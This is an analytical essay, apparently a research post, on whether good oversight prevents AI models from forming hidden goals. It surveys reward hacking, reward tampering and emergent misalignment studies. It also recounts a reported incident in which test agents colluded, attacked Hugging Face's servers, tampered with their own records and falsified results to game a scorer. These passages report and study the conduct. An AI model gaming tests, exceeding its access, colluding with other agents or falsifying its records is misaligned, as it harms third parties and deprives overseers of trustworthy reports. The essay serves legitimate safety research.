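When half of the malicious users can evade the monitor, making evasion harder helps four times as much as improving the monitor's judgement. Better judgement helps almost five times as much as making evasion harder when only one in twenty can evade it. A funder would need to know what each improvement costs, and there seems to be no published comparison. But AISI's experts needed only six hours to get past GPT-5.5's computer security safeguards, which suggests that resistance to evasion should often come first. Research on resisting evasion also looks less like product research, since Ren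 and colleagues cite methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

Dangerous-capability evaluations complement spending on security and access restrictions more than they compete with it. These measures are expensive and can block useful work, so a developer needs a reliable test to know when they are justified.

### Where the objection is strongest

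Process supervision for mathematics and code is the clearest case of research that companies will do anyway. Programs can check many of the results, customers and developers notice failures, and companies already build verifiers for mathematics. Much the same is true of critic models that find bugs in code.

Companies are almost as likely to do weak-to-strong research anyway. A method that reliably drew out a model's skills would be very profitable, and without scheming it might also solve the oversight problem for work that nobody can check. Outside funders could still pay for tests of whether such methods fail silently when no correct labels exist, because a company can sell a product without knowing whether they do.

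Whether companies would develop critiques, debate and task splitting anyway depends more on the work being checked than on the method. Companies will build agents that divide up tasks, but they have less reason to keep the parts in a form that a lawyer or doctor can inspect if customers never ask to see them. They have the least commercial reason to develop these methods for research whose quality only a few experts can judge, which includes much of safety research.

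The objection that companies would do this research anyway is weakest for independent tools that elicit and grade dangerous capabilities. Judging borderline requests also protects people who aren't customers, so sales are a poor reason to expect companies to do it well. For that work, a funder's main doubt should be whether the same money would prevent more harm if spent on access control or stronger safeguards.

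## Whether the absence of hidden goals depends on good oversight

If good oversight is part of the reason models have no hidden goals, it would be a mistake for a funder who assumes they have none to put the money into access control and let oversight research wait. The funder would be like a town that removes its water filters because it has no cholera, when the filters are what prevent it.

People who suppose that no model has hidden goals might mean that models would have none however developers trained them. A developer could then drop any oversight method without the risk of creating hidden goals. Or they might mean only that models have none under present training. A developer who stopped judging work carefully would change that training, and could no longer count on the supposition. Which meaning to adopt depends on whether flawed feedback can teach a model bad aims.

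### From a flawed reward to a hidden goal

The path that Shah and colleagues propose, from specification gaming through goal misgeneralization to hidden goals, is easiest to follow in their example of the coding system with weak tests:

1. The reward counts deployed changes instead of good code.
2. The system learns to aim at getting changes deployed. This goal fits its training at least as well as the goal of writing good code.
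3. The goal carries over to new situations and longer periods.
4. The system becomes able to plan and knows that its developers would object, so it has a reason to hide what it is doing.

Training may also reward habits such as acquiring resources, seeking influence and hiding bad behaviour from overseers, all of which would help with the last step. Shah and colleagues treat flattery as an early case of influence-seeking that human feedback reinforces.

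They are "most uncertain about" the third step. They rate it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on which goals a model tends to learn and where people use it.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) explains the difference between exploiting a reward and adopting a goal by comparing two students. One copies homework to get a good grade. The other has come to want the A+ for its own sake, and cheats on the final exam to get it. A teacher who catches either student once may not be able to tell which kind it is.

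Better judgement affects the first two steps. If reviewers miss weak tests, a system that aims to be deployed gets more reward than one that aims to write good code, because it can also take shortcuts. If reviewers miss nothing, the two systems get the same reward, so training no longer favours the wrong goal, though it doesn't rule it out.

A system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Good oversight can therefore be only part of the reason a model has no hidden goals.

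### From small exploits to larger ones

Denison and colleagues tested an early part of this path in 2024. They trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit, starting with ones that rewarded minor faults such as flattery. They then placed the models in a new environment where the models could rewrite the code that calculated their reward. The models occasionally did so, although nobody had trained them to.

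*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on a graded series of exploits went on to tamper with their reward less than 1% of the time. Neither further training against exploits nor training to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The experiment shows that small exploits can lead to larger ones, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training, which may never contain such a carefully graded series. Reward tampering is also a form of specification gaming and doesn't require a long-term goal.

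In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models learned to exploit rewards in the kind of environments the company uses to train its products, and then misbehaved more broadly. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, one model seemed aligned in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the misalignment.

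The most surprising result was that strictly warning models during training not to exploit the reward increased the misalignment, while telling them they were allowed to exploit it reduced the misalignment. One plausible explanation is that being rewarded for cheating teaches a model to disregard its developers' wishes only if they had forbidden the cheating.

Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme studied a similar technique in 2025, called inoculation prompting. They changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, such as code written to pass particular tests. When they then used the model with normal prompts, they found that it had learned less of the unwanted behaviour and that its useful skills had hardly suffered. They present this as an alternative for cases where better oversight would be difficult or expensive.

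This weakens the argument that the absence of hidden goals depends on good oversight, because a developer may be able to keep a flawed reward and still prevent much of the damage. However, the developer can ask for an unwanted behaviour by name only after recognising that the model might learn it, and discovering this is itself a task for oversight. A model that earns its reward by cheating also gets no practice at the work it was supposed to do.

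Learning to exploit rewards does not always lead to broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two OpenAI models, versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o, that had learned to exploit rewards. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, as did the comparison models. But in the GPT-4o version, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active than usual. A score of 0% on one test is only partly reassuring, since Anthropic's model behaved well in one setting and badly in another.

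### How strong the effect might be

Rohin Shah, first author of DeepMind's plan, has said the aim of debate and similar methods is to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack". In a forum discussion started by Zach Stein-Perlman, Shah says he hopes this will make misaligned models less likely. He expects it to reduce reward hacking especially, and probably scheming too.

Another researcher in the discussion agrees that bad rewards make serious misalignment more likely, but doesn't think the effect would be "overwhelmingly strong". Shah replies that he is quite uncertain and that the effect could be large. They disagree only about the size of the effect. Even on the more sceptical view, a developer has some reason to avoid bad rewards, unless avoiding them is very expensive.

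Published opinion is similarly divided. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says recent evidence suggests that reward hacking generalizes widely. But it lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of the term, which makes it harder to tell whether the evidence shows a habit spreading to new situations or a new goal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that some wrong goals may arise and escape detection, but argues that no known example comes close to what a catastrophe would require. Many examples involve very simple systems, such as an agent in a game that learned to collect keys at the expense of opening chests. Any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. The paper also reports that a model told to cure cancer as quickly as possible understood that it should not pursue this goal at all costs.

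The point about simple systems is good, but the one about understanding is weaker, because a model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. About 700 of the 1,200 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

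The test helped cause the trouble. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to calculate the hidden text without breaking in, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer did not check the record, so they could have submitted the text and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, and hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face's servers.

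The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Each attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
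| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

These motives fit specification gaming much better than a hidden long-term goal. OpenAI had given the agents a test to pass, and nearly everything they did was aimed at passing it, even when their methods were extreme. Evidence of a long-term goal could include agents giving up a good score to keep access to a system after the test, or behaving well in the test because they expected a better opportunity later. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

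Even so, the incident makes the narrow assumption harder to defend. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% of the records contained some falsified results, though all those they saw were small, obvious tests of the technique. So for the length of the test, many agents knowingly pursued an aim against their developer's wishes, and some tried to hide the evidence. That is close to a hidden goal, although a short-lived one. A defender of the narrow assumption can reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer as part of gaming the test.

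A desire for a high score doesn't explain everything either, because some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing in order to collect information for the others. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigators did not look into it.

They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so the incident is not direct evidence that flawed rewards caused it. They did not carefully check the classification of motives either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and copies of it had taken part in the attack.

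One of the investigators gives a more alarmed personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack "a major warning shot". That view is compatible with a finding of specification gaming, because knowing that the attackers only want to pass a test does little to help the company whose servers they are attacking.

### Evidence that hidden goals are absent

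Anyone can check which arguments still hold by assuming that AI systems have no hidden goals. But concluding that they have none requires evidence, and a lack of proof that hidden goals exist is not enough.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control over AI. Only one covered goal misgeneralization, and the behaviour in it may have been merely random or inconsistent. None of the studies gave strong grounds to expect the same results in real use. Uuk and colleagues therefore call the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", by which they mean the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They warn that weak evidence is not a reason to dismiss the risk. The models they cover date from mid-2025 or earlier.

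A developer could test its own model for hidden goals, but the value of a clean result depends on how often the test would catch one. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden goal, and the test never raises a false alarm. If it catches hidden goals half of the time, the chance that the model has one after a clean result is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

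If it catches them 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. It is hard to know which figure applies. Researchers can measure how well a test finds goals they planted themselves, but the test may work less well on goals that arise in training. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried had this problem with flawed code.

Shah and colleagues describe several arguments a developer might make that a model is safe. One is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They expect this argument to stop working soon, and it is not evidence about the model's goals. Another is that people would notice harmful outputs in time to prevent the harm, which could also be true of a model with hidden goals. Researchers might one day understand a model's internal workings well enough to certify that it is safe, but they are far from that now.

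The remaining argument, based on incentives, is that if training consistently rewarded the intended goal, the model probably has that goal. The coin example shows why this isn't conclusive, but developers can already work on it. The argument assumes good oversight, so a developer who relies on it can't then cite the model's good goals as a reason to abandon that oversight.

The strict assumption can contain a similar premise, since one way to satisfy it is with perfect feedback, which oversight research tries to approach. The narrow assumption allows flawed feedback, but if Shah is right that the effect could be large, developers should not expect to have bad feedback without hidden goals for long.

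More evidence about the causes of misbehaviour would help settle how large the effect is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers could read more than a thousand records but could not run the main model involved.
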